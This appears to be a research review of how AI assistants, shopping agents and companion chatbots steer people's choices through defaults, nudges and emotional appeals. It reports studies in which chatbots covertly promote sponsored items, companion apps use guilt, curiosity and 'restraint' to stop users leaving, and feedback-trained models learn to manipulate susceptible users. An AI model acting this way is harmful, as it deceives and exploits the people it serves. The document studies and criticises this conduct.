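The flight tests measured what models recommend, which matters only if people follow the advice. Werner and colleagues had participants discuss two products with a GPT-4 shopping assistant before making a hypothetical purchase. Hidden instructions told the assistant to steer them towards one of the products without lying. By comparing people steered towards each product, the team estimated that about 36% would have switched if the assistant had favoured the other one. Because this compares steering in opposite directions, the shift from a neutral assistant would be smaller, perhaps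 about half.

Thirty-nine percent of participants didn't notice the steering. The effect was stronger among them, but also significant among those who did notice. Warning people that an assistant is biased might therefore help less than hoped. The assistant also gave reasons and praised the favoured product, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of choice architecture.

Zac and Gal gave 265 participants €15 each to buy a piece of clothing on Amazon and let them keep whatever they didn't spend. Some used ordinary search, while others had help from ChatGPT, Gemini or a version of ChatGPT instructed to promote more expensive items. People with an AI assistant spent more, and those with the modified ChatGPT spent over a euro more on average. Their purchases did not have better customer ratings.

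Participants with AI help also reported less trust and found the task harder, so greater confidence in the assistant doesn't explain the extra spending. Zac and Gal attribute it to the brands the chatbots displayed and, in the pushy version, to slightly more positive and emotional wording. But customer ratings are a rough measure of quality, and someone might reasonably pay an extra euro for a shirt that lasts longer.

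Sunstein (2024), in *Choice engines and paternalistic AI*, argues that AI "choice engines" could save consumers money and time, and protect their health, by making up for missing information and short-sightedness. Sunstein also warns that self-interested companies could use such engines to exploit these weaknesses. A flight assistant that sorts by total cost, including baggage fees, would help users, but they may find it hard to distinguish from one that exploits them.

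### When the agent does the choosing

Yeung distinguishes systems that guide a person's decision from systems that decide automatically. An agent that books a traveller's flight on its own belongs to the second group. The airline's website then influences the agent rather than the traveller, who may see only a confirmation email.

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models with people in a mock online shop. Each agent looked at two similar products and put one in the basket. The researchers altered the pages before the agent saw them, for example by adding "This product is a best seller!" under a product's name. They ran more than 80,000 trials and collected 1,500 decisions from 30 people. The figures below show, for people and four of the models, how many percentage points each feature added to a product's chance of being chosen when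 the two products could differ in price and rating.

| Chooser | Seen first | Higher rated | Cheaper | Nudged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.0 | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 |
| GPT-5 | 16.7 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 |
| o4 Mini | 11.1 | 81.2 | 12.4 | 8.5 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 88.8 | 2.9 | −0.9 | 0.5 |

Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are more susceptible than people on every dimension they measured, but only eight of the 17 models responded to nudges more strongly than people did, and the other nine responded less strongly. The very large nudge effects, up to 62 points for GPT-4o, come from trials in which both products had the same price and rating, and the team didn't run those trials with people.

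Also, some of this behavior probably isn't bias. A shopper with no other instructions has good reason to choose the cheaper or better-rated product, so an agent that does so consistently may be serving its user well. Some of the nudges are also informative. The most effective one was a statement that the product was the top pick of the review site Wirecutter, which is useful to know if it's true. "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" changes the price, so it isn't a nudge in Thaler and Sunstein's sense.

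The order effects are harder to defend. GPT-4.1 Nano almost always chose whichever product appeared first. When ratings were equal, most models favoured the second product. A seller who knew which model a customer used could exploit its order bias.

Defaults have a strong effect on agents as well. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, had 3,600 agents, running on six recent models, choose between two products in each of six categories in a simulated supermarket. Each product was nudged for half of the agents, so the nudged products would get 50% of the choices if nudging had no effect. With reasoning switched off, agents kept a preselected product about 92% of the time. They chose a product labelled as having the highest customer satisfaction about 96% of the time.

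More reasoning weakened the effect of the default and slightly strengthened the effect of the satisfaction label. At a high reasoning setting, agents kept the default 86% of the time but followed the label 98% of the time. The size of the change varied widely between models. Gemini 3.5 Flash went from keeping the default in 84% of choices to 48%, about chance level, while GPT-5.4-mini went from following the label in 91% of choices to 99%. One explanation is that an agent that thinks longer looks for reasons to choose an option, and the label provides one, whereas the default provides hardly any unless the agent takes it as a recommendation.

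Faster agents may be more susceptible to defaults. *Nudging Decision Models* (Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with three "decision models", which pick from a list of options without generating text. These kept the default in 97.5% to 99.9% of choices and followed the satisfaction label in 75% to 96%. The setup differed slightly, so the comparison with ordinary agents is rough. Companies have an obvious reason to use such models, since a whole shopping trip took about six seconds and cost around a tenth of a cent.

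In these supermarket experiments, the user expressed no preference between the products, which probably makes nudges look stronger than they would be for a user with clear preferences. When Cherep and colleagues told agents that the user didn't trust expert recommendations, the nudges had almost no effect. Agents told that the user valued such recommendations followed them nearly every time, with little regard for price or ratings. A short statement of preferences may therefore protect users, but agents tend to give it too much weight.

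Sellers already seem to be adapting to agents, whether or not they mean to. Frey and Ethayarajh call a change that influences AI agents without making things materially worse for human shoppers a "mecha-nudge". They looked for such changes in more than six million listings on Etsy, a marketplace for independent sellers. They had GPT-5-mini decide whether to select each product, and then trained a smaller model to predict those decisions with and without the text of the listing. The measure they used is

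I(X → Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

where X is the listing and Y the agent's decision. H(Y) is the smaller model's average uncertainty about the decision when it can't see the listing, and H(Y | X) is its uncertainty when it can. The difference, in bits, shows how much the text helps to predict what an agent will do.

This difference grew by 0.143 bits after the release of ChatGPT, more than 40% of the largest possible increase. In a study with human readers, Frey and Ethayarajh found little or no change. The increase doesn't show that agents now select more products, since clearer text can also make a rejection more predictable. The data are also observational, so sellers may have copied successful listings without thinking about AI. But after ChatGPT's release, and not before, listings with more of this machine-usable information also had more reviews, a rough sign of sales.

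### Whether agents narrow people's choices

Even when nobody is trying to influence people, agents can also change what they get. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B\*\*\*\* Effect*, took pairs of Facebook pages that a user already followed and asked GPT-4o which one the user should follow next. They did this 50 times for each of 1,000 users. An agent that knew nothing about the user tended to pick the more popular page. An agent with a profile of the user did so less, but its picks covered a narrower range of topics. These effects were small, about 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations.

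In a second study, 348 people chose films, books or podcasts from a catalogue of 150 items, and agents chose from the same catalogue on their behalf. The generic agent's choices were 2.2 standard deviations more mainstream than people's own, while the personalised agent's were 0.74 standard deviations more distinctive. The evidence that agents push everyone towards the same popular items is therefore good for generic agents but mixed for personalised ones. Loss of variety within one person's choices is the bigger concern with personalisation, since in both studies the personalised agent chose from a narrower range of topics than the generic one.

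The second study also tested ranking. Some participants saw the catalogue in random order, while others saw it sorted by ChatGPT, either generically or for them personally. The order made almost no difference to how distinctive or varied their choices were. It may still have changed which titles they picked, which would matter to a sponsor. But these participants could see all 150 items and revise their lists, whereas someone who asks an assistant for a flight gets three or four options.

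## How AI systems read, express and provoke emotion

The storage company's assistant could leave every option in place and still keep the customer by changing how cancelling feels. Psychologists distinguish two kinds of emotion in decisions. An integral emotion is about the choice itself, like dread at losing ten years of photos. An incidental emotion comes from something else, such as an argument at breakfast, and carries over into the choice. Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2016) point out in *The Arithmetic of Emotion* that researchers have mostly studied one or the other, so they know little about how the two combine.

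### How feelings change decisions

Integral emotions are often useful. *Emotion and Decision Making* (Lerner, Li and colleagues, 2014) describes patients with damage to a part of the brain that connects emotion with thought. In experiments, these patients keep choosing a riskier financial option, even to the point of bankruptcy, although they understand it is worse. They seem to lack the twinge of fear that stops other people. But integral emotions can also mislead people. Someone afraid of flying may drive instead, which is far more dangerous over the same distance.

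An early experiment by Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky showed how incidental emotions might affect judgment. People read upsetting or cheerful newspaper stories and then estimated how many people die from various causes. Those who had read the upsetting stories gave higher estimates, even for causes of death unrelated to the stories.

Two unpleasant emotions can have opposite effects on how people judge risk. In their appraisal-tendency framework, Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner proposed that each emotion brings its own way of judging situations. Anger comes with a sense of certainty and control, while fear comes with uncertainty and a lack of control. In their experiments, angry people judged risks optimistically and fearful people pessimistically. If the theory is right, a chatbot that makes someone angry could push them towards a gamble that a frightened person would avoid.

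The evidence that feelings carry over in this way has weakened. *The influence of incidental emotions on decision-making under risk and uncertainty* (2022) pooled 28 experiments and found that emotions differed in their effects, but only partly as the theory predicts. Lu, Efendić and Feldman got mixed results when they repeated one of Lerner and Keltner's studies, as Chambers (2024) explains in *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework*. The largest test, *Incidental emotions and financial risk-taking* (2026), had 7,000 participants. Film clips made them happy, sad, afraid or angry, as intended, but had no detectable effect on how much risk they then took with real money.

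That experiment covers only one kind of decision, but putting people in a mood doesn't look like a reliable way to steer them. A manipulator would probably do better to attach a feeling to the option itself, as fear and guilt appeals do.

Appeals to fear and guilt have modest effects. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined studies of messages meant to frighten people into changing their attitudes, intentions or behaviour, and found an average effect of d = 0.29. *When guilt works* found an average effect of 0.19 across 26 studies with 7,512 participants, counting changes in feelings and attitudes as well as behaviour. Both kinds of appeal also did poorly in the policy conversations of Google DeepMind's manipulation trials.

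The effect of guilt depends on how close people are to the one they have harmed and on whether the message offers a way to make amends. A chatbot that pleads with a user to stay provides an apparent victim and a very easy way to make amends. The average effect of guilt in charity leaflets and health campaigns may therefore not apply to companion chatbots, which are conversational AI products sold as friends, partners or confidants.

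George Loewenstein's theory, summarised in *An Integrative Appraisal Model of Epistemic Curiosity*, describes curiosity as a feeling of deprivation that arises when people notice a gap between what they know and what they want to know. According to *Knowledge Gap Illustrations Spark Curiosity*, the theory predicts that curiosity is strongest when people know enough to see what is missing but not enough to fill it in, and that it vanishes once they close the gap. People can be curious even when they don't expect to enjoy the answer. *The Impact of Epistemic Curiosity on Traffic Risky Behavior* describes experiments by Hsee and Ruan in which participants chose to touch or look at disgusting things despite a warning that these would be unpleasant.

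Someone who hints at a secret creates this feeling by withholding information, so curiosity doesn't belong entirely to the emotional channel.

### From Picard's programme to present chatbots

Rosalind Picard of MIT began the research programme on machines and emotion in the 1990s. Her book *Affective Computing* (1997) defines the field as computing that relates to, arises from or deliberately influences emotion, though much of the early work was about recognising it. A system that both recognises and influences emotion goes through four steps: sensing, inferring an emotional state, choosing a response and learning from the reaction.

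**Sensing.** Text gives a system the words, the punctuation, and the length and timing of each message. A microphone adds pitch, loudness, speed and pauses. A camera captures movements of the face, which software often breaks down into small units such as a raised eyebrow or a tightened lip. Sensors on the body can also be used. *Toward Machine Emotional Intelligence* (Picard, Vyzas and Healey, 2001) reported telling eight emotional states apart 81% of the time from muscle tension, pulse, breathing and skin conductance. All the recordings came from one person, who deliberately called up each emotion over several weeks. The result showed that a machine could learn one person's patterns, which is much easier than reading a stranger's emotions.

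The system must then infer a feeling from these signals. Language models do very well on written tests of this. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) gave six models five tests that ask, for example, what someone in a described situation is likely to feel or should do about it. The models averaged 81% on these tests, where people had averaged 56%. Stronger models have since replaced all six, so current scores are probably higher.

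But these tests describe the situation in a tidy paragraph, and the correct answer is the one experts or most people agreed on. A chatbot has much less information when a person types "fine, whatever" at midnight.

Software that reads faces has a weaker record. *A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers for facial affect recognition* (Dupré, Krumhuber and colleagues, 2020) tested eight commercial products on videos of people expressing basic emotions. The products named the emotion correctly in 48% to 62% of videos, and human viewers did so in about 72%. Newer systems may well have closed this gap.

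Better software would not solve a more basic problem, which is that facial expressions don't map reliably onto feelings. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reached this conclusion in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a review of the research. Adults in the studies scowled only about 30% of the time when they were angry. People also scowl when they are concentrating or confused, so a scowl isn't good evidence of anger either. The link between expressions and feelings also varies between cultures and situations.

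Accuracy figures for emotion recognition systems are weak evidence that the systems detect what people feel. Developers usually train and test these systems on labels from onlookers, who say what emotion a face or voice seems to show. A system could agree with the onlookers every time and still be wrong about what the person felt. Checking against the person's own report would help, but people sometimes misdescribe their feelings, and few datasets include such reports.

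The objection has less force against a companion chatbot, which doesn't need to infer much about how a user feels. It has the user's words as well as their tone, and often months of earlier conversations. Users also frequently just tell it things like "I'm lonely tonight".

Older systems often had explicit rules for responding to emotion, such as offering help when a student looked frustrated. In a current chatbot, the same network processes the message and produces the reply, so there may be no separate step that labels the user's emotion. The reply depends on training and on the written instructions that define the chatbot's character. Those instructions can lead it to express delight, jealousy or hurt in words, and in a voice product through tone as well. Users may respond to these expressions whether or not the chatbot feels anything.

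A company can use people's reactions to its chatbot to change later replies. Chai's paper *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company did this with its companion app. Chai trained a second model to predict which replies would keep people talking. The chatbot drafted several replies to each message and sent the one this model scored highest. In tests with groups of 10,000 new users, this lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised the share of users who came back by more than 30%.

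This procedure doesn't refer to emotion, but it would select emotional appeals if they kept people talking. OpenAI had a related problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering and agreeable. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company said that it had added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the signals that had limited flattery.

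Training on user feedback can produce targeted manipulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving normally with the rest. Real users are less predictable than simulated ones, so it's unclear how easily this would happen in a product.

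A company can influence people's feelings without measuring them accurately, or at all, by keeping whichever replies get the desired reaction. Inferring people's emotions therefore matters less than critics and promoters of emotion recognition tend to assume.

### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

The most detailed evidence on emotional tactics in real products comes from a study of companion apps by De Freitas and colleagues, which looks at the moment when a user tries to leave. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that about 11% to 20% of users in the study's data said goodbye before leaving. After longer conversations, the share rose to more than half on some apps. A company that earns money from engagement can tell from a goodbye that it is about to lose the user's attention.

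The team audited six apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish, which focuses on mental health and wellness. It collected 200 replies to farewells from each, 1,200 in all. The apps and their replies were real, but the users weren't. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, and then the researchers sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two people independently sorted the replies into six tactics:

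- **Premature exit:** suggesting that the user is leaving too soon.
- **Fear of missing out:** hinting at something the user will miss, such as a selfie.
- **Emotional neglect:** implying that leaving hurts the chatbot.
- **Pressure to respond:** pressing the user with questions.
- **Ignoring the goodbye:** carrying on as if the user hadn't said it.
- **Restraint:** implying that the user can't leave without permission, for example by describing the chatbot grabbing the user's arm.

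At least one of these appeared in 59% of PolyBuzz's replies, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.AI's, 13.5% of Chai's and none of Flourish's. The reported average of 37.4% covers only the 1,000 replies from the five apps other than Flourish. Across all 1,200 replies, the rate would be 31%.

An earlier version of the paper gave the average as 43%. PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika and Character.AI alone average 43.4%, and adding Chai, which has the lowest rate of the five, brings this down to 37.4%. The average therefore probably fell because it now includes Chai, not because the apps improved.

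De Freitas and colleagues take Flourish as evidence that companion apps don't have to manipulate people. That seems right, but the comparison can't show why Flourish differs, because it was also the only one of the six apps that didn't sell premium extras. Chai complicates any explanation based on profit alone, since it carried advertising and had openly optimised for engagement, yet used manipulative tactics much less than PolyBuzz or Talkie.

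The audit also does not show where the tactics come from. They could result from training on engagement, from a developer's instructions, or from imitation of dramatic dialogue in the training data. On Character.AI, PolyBuzz and Talkie, the researchers chatted with randomly selected popular characters. Some of these may be possessive by design, and users who choose such characters would probably expect a jealous goodbye.

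### How well the farewell tactics work

The researchers then ran three experiments with what they reported as 3,300 American adults. In the first, 1,161 people talked for 15 minutes with a GPT-4 chatbot called Jessie and then had to say goodbye. Jessie answered with either a kind farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people only read a short exchange ending with one of the replies and said how they would feel about the app.

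The table shows how common each tactic was among the manipulative replies in the audit, what people did after the chatbot's reply in the first experiment, and how inclined the readers were to stop using the app. The researchers didn't test the tactic of ignoring the goodbye, which appeared in 3% of manipulative replies. Some replies used more than one tactic.

| Chatbot's reply | Share in audit | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit (0–100) |
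|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Premature exit | 34% | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 21% | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |
| Pressure to respond | 20% | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Fear of missing out | 16% | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Restraint | 13% | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |

All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral goodbye did. The reported "up to 14-fold" increase is in messages sent after a fear-of-missing-out reply, "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." The ratio is large because people who got a neutral goodbye sent hardly any messages. In absolute terms, the most effective tactic gained about three and a half messages and 82 seconds.

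Even that may overstate the effect of manipulation. The neutral reply closed the conversation, whereas "I want to say one more thing" practically requires an answer. The experiment had no comparison reply that invited an answer harmlessly, such as a question about the user's evening, so it's hard to know how much of the increase comes from manipulation. Participants also said goodbye because the experiment told them to, so many probably had no pressing reason to go. On the other hand, they had known Jessie for only 15 minutes, and a person who has confided in a companion for a year might find it harder to leave.

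The researchers asked participants how they had felt just after the reply, to find out why they stayed. Curiosity explained part of the fear-of-missing-out reply's effect on time, messages and words. Anger helped to explain the extra messages and words for every tactic, but not the extra time, which suggests that annoyed people stayed just long enough to object. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the effects. The analysis relies on correlations between feelings and behaviour, so it supports these explanations but doesn't prove them.

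Participants' messages also suggest that politeness influenced them even where guilt did not. The team read 250 conversations in which the participant sent at least one more message after saying they were leaving. In about three quarters of them, the person repeated that they were leaving. 43% included a polite answer, and 15% included pushback such as "Sorry that's a little creepy". Some people reassured the chatbot that it had been "more than enough". Everyone in this sample who got the fear-of-missing-out reply showed curiosity, typically by writing "Sure what is it?".

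The remaining experiment, with 1,160 people, compared five-minute with fifteen-minute conversations and tested only the fear-of-missing-out reply. The reply worked equally well after both. People who received it rated their curiosity at about 68 out of 100, compared with about 51 after a neutral goodbye, but their expected enjoyment was the same. This experiment gives stronger evidence than the first that curiosity can keep people in a conversation they don't expect to enjoy more. It provides little evidence about guilt or attachment, which may take weeks to build up.

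The tactics carry very different risks for a company. Restraint and emotional neglect made readers much more inclined to quit, warn others and think the company should be liable. Fear of missing out produced no significant increase on any of these measures, although it kept people longest. The mild dark pattern in Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment similarly avoided a backlash.

In Karpas (2026), *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, De Freitas says that people are not very good at detecting manipulation that uses fear of missing out. That is a little too strong, since readers in the experiment rated such a reply as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, though they didn't hold it against the company. Noticing the manipulation also seems to help, as De Freitas and colleagues report that people who perceived an intention to manipulate were less likely to stay in the conversation out of curiosity.

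### Attachment over weeks and months

A fifteen-minute chat can't show what happens when someone talks to the same companion every day. In the 1990s, the MIT sociologist Sherry Turkle noticed that owners of the Tamagotchi, an egg-shaped toy with a digital creature that "died" without care, became attached to it even though they knew it wasn't alive. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* describes De Freitas's more recent theory, which treats AI companions as targets of both attachment and caregiving. In this theory, people go to the companion for comfort, as they would to a partner, and also feel that they should look after it. Feeling responsible for the companion would help explain why people politely answer a plea like "I need you!" even when they know a machine produced it.

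Attachment isn't harmful in itself. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) lists better emotional well-being, greater autonomy and better relationships with other people among the possible benefits. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), from De Freitas's own group, reports that talking with an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking with another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. The relief recurred daily over a week, which is still a short period.

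A bond with a chatbot may also help treatment. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot that clinicians helped train, for four weeks with adults who had depression, anxiety or an eating disorder. Their symptoms improved more than those of a group on a waiting list, and they rated their bond with the chatbot about as highly as patients usually rate their bond with a therapist. A waiting list is an easy comparison to beat. Therabot's developers also designed it for treatment and had staff monitor the conversations, so the result doesn't carry over to an app that earns more the longer people stay.

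Two larger trials of general-purpose chatbots found less benefit. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from MIT and OpenAI, had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Voice seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but the advantage was smaller among heavy users. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness but less emotional dependence than open-ended ones. We would not expect the lower dependence if intimate talk were the main cause of reliance.

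People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end of the study. But participants chose how much to use it, so lonely people may simply have talked to it more.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) got closer to testing attachment itself in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted a model's internal activity to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly, and ran randomised trials with 3,532 people. Over a month, people found relationship-seeking models less appealing to talk to, but still showed signs of wanting to continue. They came to see such a model more as a friend than as a tool. A month of use had no detectable benefit for their psychological or social health.

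People in the trial wanted to keep using the companion without enjoying it more, which resembles what happened after the fear-of-missing-out reply. The cause is probably different, because curiosity about one message disappears once the user reads it. The trial counts against the idea that people keep coming back because the companion is good for them, but it doesn't show that a month with a relationship-seeking model makes the average person worse off.

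These trials mostly recruited adults who were willing to talk to a chatbot for a study, so they provide little evidence about people who choose a companion because they are already isolated, or about children. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* mentions talking soft toys for children as young as three and a companion in the Grok app, which was reportedly rated for ages 12 and over when the companion launched.

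### Character.AI's bankruptcy and its users' chats

Character.AI used manipulative farewells in about a quarter of the audited replies. The company filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Earlier that year, it settled several lawsuits accusing it of pushing teenagers towards self-harm and suicide. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) describes the case of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide in 2024 after a romantic and sexual relationship with one of the company's characters.

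Character.AI planned to sell its assets, including users' accounts and conversations. State attorneys general objected that the data covered more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. By late November, 42 attorneys general opposed the sale of the chats, arguing that the company had promised never to sell users' data, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*. The company replied that its privacy policy allowed the transfer. The official who oversees bankruptcy cases for the Justice Department wanted the court to appoint a privacy ombudsman, but at the end of October the judge only encouraged the company to consider one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026).

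*Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes a chatbot character posing as a therapist, which told testers from two consumer groups, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." Such a false promise of privacy encourages trust, so it works through both emotion and information.

The chats are valuable partly because a new owner could use them to train a companion. They record what millions of people confided and which replies kept them talking, so the companion could learn to get other people to confide and keep talking. Jones also argues that the models may have been built from data the company had no right to collect, in which case removing the chats from the sale would not solve the problem.

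Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, backed by the investment firm Octave Advisors, won Character.AI's platform at auction in early December with a bid of over $32 million. The purchase includes the brand, the apps and the AI models. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.AI says the service will continue and user data will go to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of people under 18. The court must still approve the sale.

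## Whether the two channels can be separated

The photo-storage assistant could put "pause" at the top of the list and, in the same reply, say it will be sad to see the customer go. If the customer pauses the plan, either could be the reason. Some lists of nudges include emotional appeals, which would make such appeals a tool of choice architecture.

### Tactics that seem to use both

MINDSPACE, a 2010 checklist for British policymakers, is probably the best-known list of this kind. Whitehead (2013) gives its nine elements as messenger, incentives, norms, defaults, salience, priming, affect, commitments and ego. Social Science Space's *mindspace a simple checklist for behaviour change* (2011) introduces them as ways of changing "choice architecture", so affect appears alongside defaults. *Influencing behaviour* (Dolan, Hallsworth and colleagues, 2012) contrasts "changing minds" through information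 and incentives with "changing contexts", the settings in which people act largely automatically.

This grouping is based on how little people think when they respond. A preselected box and a frightening photograph may both work without much thought, but a designer can remove either one without the other. The list also includes incentives, which Thaler and Sunstein's definition of a nudge mostly excludes, so it looks more like a collection of effective influences than a claim that they all work in the same way.

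A more serious problem is that a single tactic can seem to belong to both channels. The button for declining an offer might read "No thanks, I don't care about my memories". The button is part of the menu, and its label is meant to cause shame. A false message that only two places are left at this price makes an option seem about to disappear and creates urgency. Loss framing describes the same discount as something the customer will lose by leaving rather than keep by staying, and it probably works because people dislike losses.

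El-Sayed and colleagues put defaults, decoys, anchoring, framing and cherry-picking under "alteration of choice environment", and stirring up negative emotions under "manipulative strategies". Loss framing could go under either heading. They accept that features can overlap and that one feature may contribute to several mechanisms. One of their examples is a fitness coach who cites scientific evidence for exercise while shaming the client's body.

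Even a plain default may work partly through emotion. If people keep a preselected option because giving it up feels like a loss, the default influences them through that feeling, even without emotional language.

### Changing one thing at a time

One way to answer these objections is to test each channel separately. The storage company could vary whether "pause" is preselected while keeping the assistant's words the same, then vary whether the assistant says it will be sad while keeping the menu the same.

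This test classifies an influence by what the designer changed, regardless of how the customer responds psychologically. A default that works through a feeling of loss still counts as choice architecture, because removing the default removes the effect. The classification is also useful in practice, since a developer can remove a default or a plea but not a customer's dislike of losses.

The test is fairly easy to apply to the shaming button. The company keeps both buttons the same size and in the same place, and compares the shaming label with a plain "No thanks". Any difference in choices then comes from the words. False scarcity needs three versions: one with no claim about places, one that says two are left, and one that says two are left and adds "Hurry, don't miss out!" The difference between the first two shows the effect of the false information, and the difference between the last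 two shows what the emotional wording adds.

The two channels are harder to separate in loss framing. The loss and gain wordings state the same fact about the same options, so an experimenter can't change the frame without also changing whatever feeling it causes. An experiment can show that the wording matters, but someone still has to judge whether to attribute the effect to choice architecture or emotional manipulation.

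To study the two channels together, the company could run a 2 × 2 experiment, which tests every combination of two changes. Suppose customers choose between two equally good storage plans, A and B. The company randomly assigns them to see plan A preselected or not, and to read an emotional appeal for plan A or not. A logit model, a standard way to describe choices between options, gives the probability of choosing A as

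P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u)), where u = 0.4 × D + 0.4 × E + k × D × E

D is 1 if plan A is preselected and 0 otherwise, and E is 1 if the customer reads the appeal and 0 otherwise. The total u measures how strongly the customer leans towards A. The interaction k is the extra effect of using both tactics together. All the values are invented for illustration.

| Illustrative share choosing plan A | No appeal | Emotional appeal |
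|---|---|---|
| Nothing preselected | 50% | 60% |
| A preselected, effects simply add (k = 0) | 60% | 69% |
| A preselected, tactics reinforce each other (k = 0.4) | 60% | 77% |
| A preselected, tactics overlap (k = −0.4) | 60% | 60% |

When the effects simply add, the resulting share is 69% rather than 70%, because they add in u, and the same increase in u moves fewer people as the share gets further from 50%. If 88% of customers already choose plan A, the same default raises the share only to about 92%. A default that gains 10 points in one study may therefore be no stronger than an appeal that gains 4 points in another.

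The tactics might reinforce each other if a customer who feels guilty sees switching away from the default as one more rejection. They might overlap if both mainly sway the same undecided customers. With k at 0.4, the default adds 10 points without the appeal and 17 points with it, so although the experiment separates the two causes, it can't give a single answer to how much of the 77% is due to each.

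Detecting an interaction takes many more people than detecting the effect of one tactic. The company can measure the default's average effect by comparing half of its customers with the other half. To measure the interaction, it has to estimate the default's effect twice, with and without the appeal, and subtract one estimate from the other. Each estimate uses only half of the customers, and the subtraction combines the errors of both. The margin of error is therefore twice as wide, and halving it takes four times as many people.

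In this example, the company would need about 830 customers for an 80% chance of detecting an average default effect of 0.4 at the 5% significance level. It would need about 3,500 to detect an interaction of 0.4, and about 14,000 to detect one of 0.2.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used a 2 × 2 design to compare two ways of making models more persuasive. One trained models to imitate successful conversations. The other used a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change the person's mind most. This selection added 2.3 percentage points to the change in people's opinions. Imitation added nothing detectable, either alone or combined with selection. The experiment varied how the models were built, not which channel they used, but it shows that a 2 × 2 design is practical.

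### The Princeton bookshop experiments

A team at Princeton University came closer to running the test in two experiments in early 2026. The 2,012 participants, all Americans who read e-books, each chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. The team selected a fifth of the books people saw at random and marked them as sponsored, so someone who ignored sponsorship would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

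There were five conditions:

- **Search placement:** Participants used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top.
- **Chat placement:** A chatbot showed five books at a time with the sponsored one first. It had instructions to ignore sponsorship.
- **Chat persuasion:** The chatbot also wrote a description of each book, with instructions to push the sponsored one and never reveal that it was doing so.
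- **Persuasion with labels:** The chatbot still pushed the sponsored books, but participants got a warning beforehand and saw a "Sponsored" label on each of them.
- **Concealed persuasion:** The chatbot had to push the sponsored books without raising suspicion, and to keep its descriptions similar in length.

The last column of the table shows how many participants both noticed a bias and correctly identified a book the system was promoting.

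| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Noticed and identified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Chat persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Persuasion with labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

Moving from a search page to a chatbot alone made little difference to the share of sponsored picks, and that difference could be due to chance. The share more than doubled when the chatbots were instructed to persuade. The team found no reliable differences between the five models the chatbots ran on, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

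Labels helped people notice the promotion but didn't clearly stop it from working. The drop in sponsored picks from 61.2% to 55.5% was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 4. The label condition also ran a few weeks after the ordinary persuasion condition, with different participants, which makes the comparison a little weaker. When the chatbot concealed its promotion, sponsored picks fell by about 20 points but were still far more common than with placement, and fewer than one participant in ten could identify what the chatbot was promoting.

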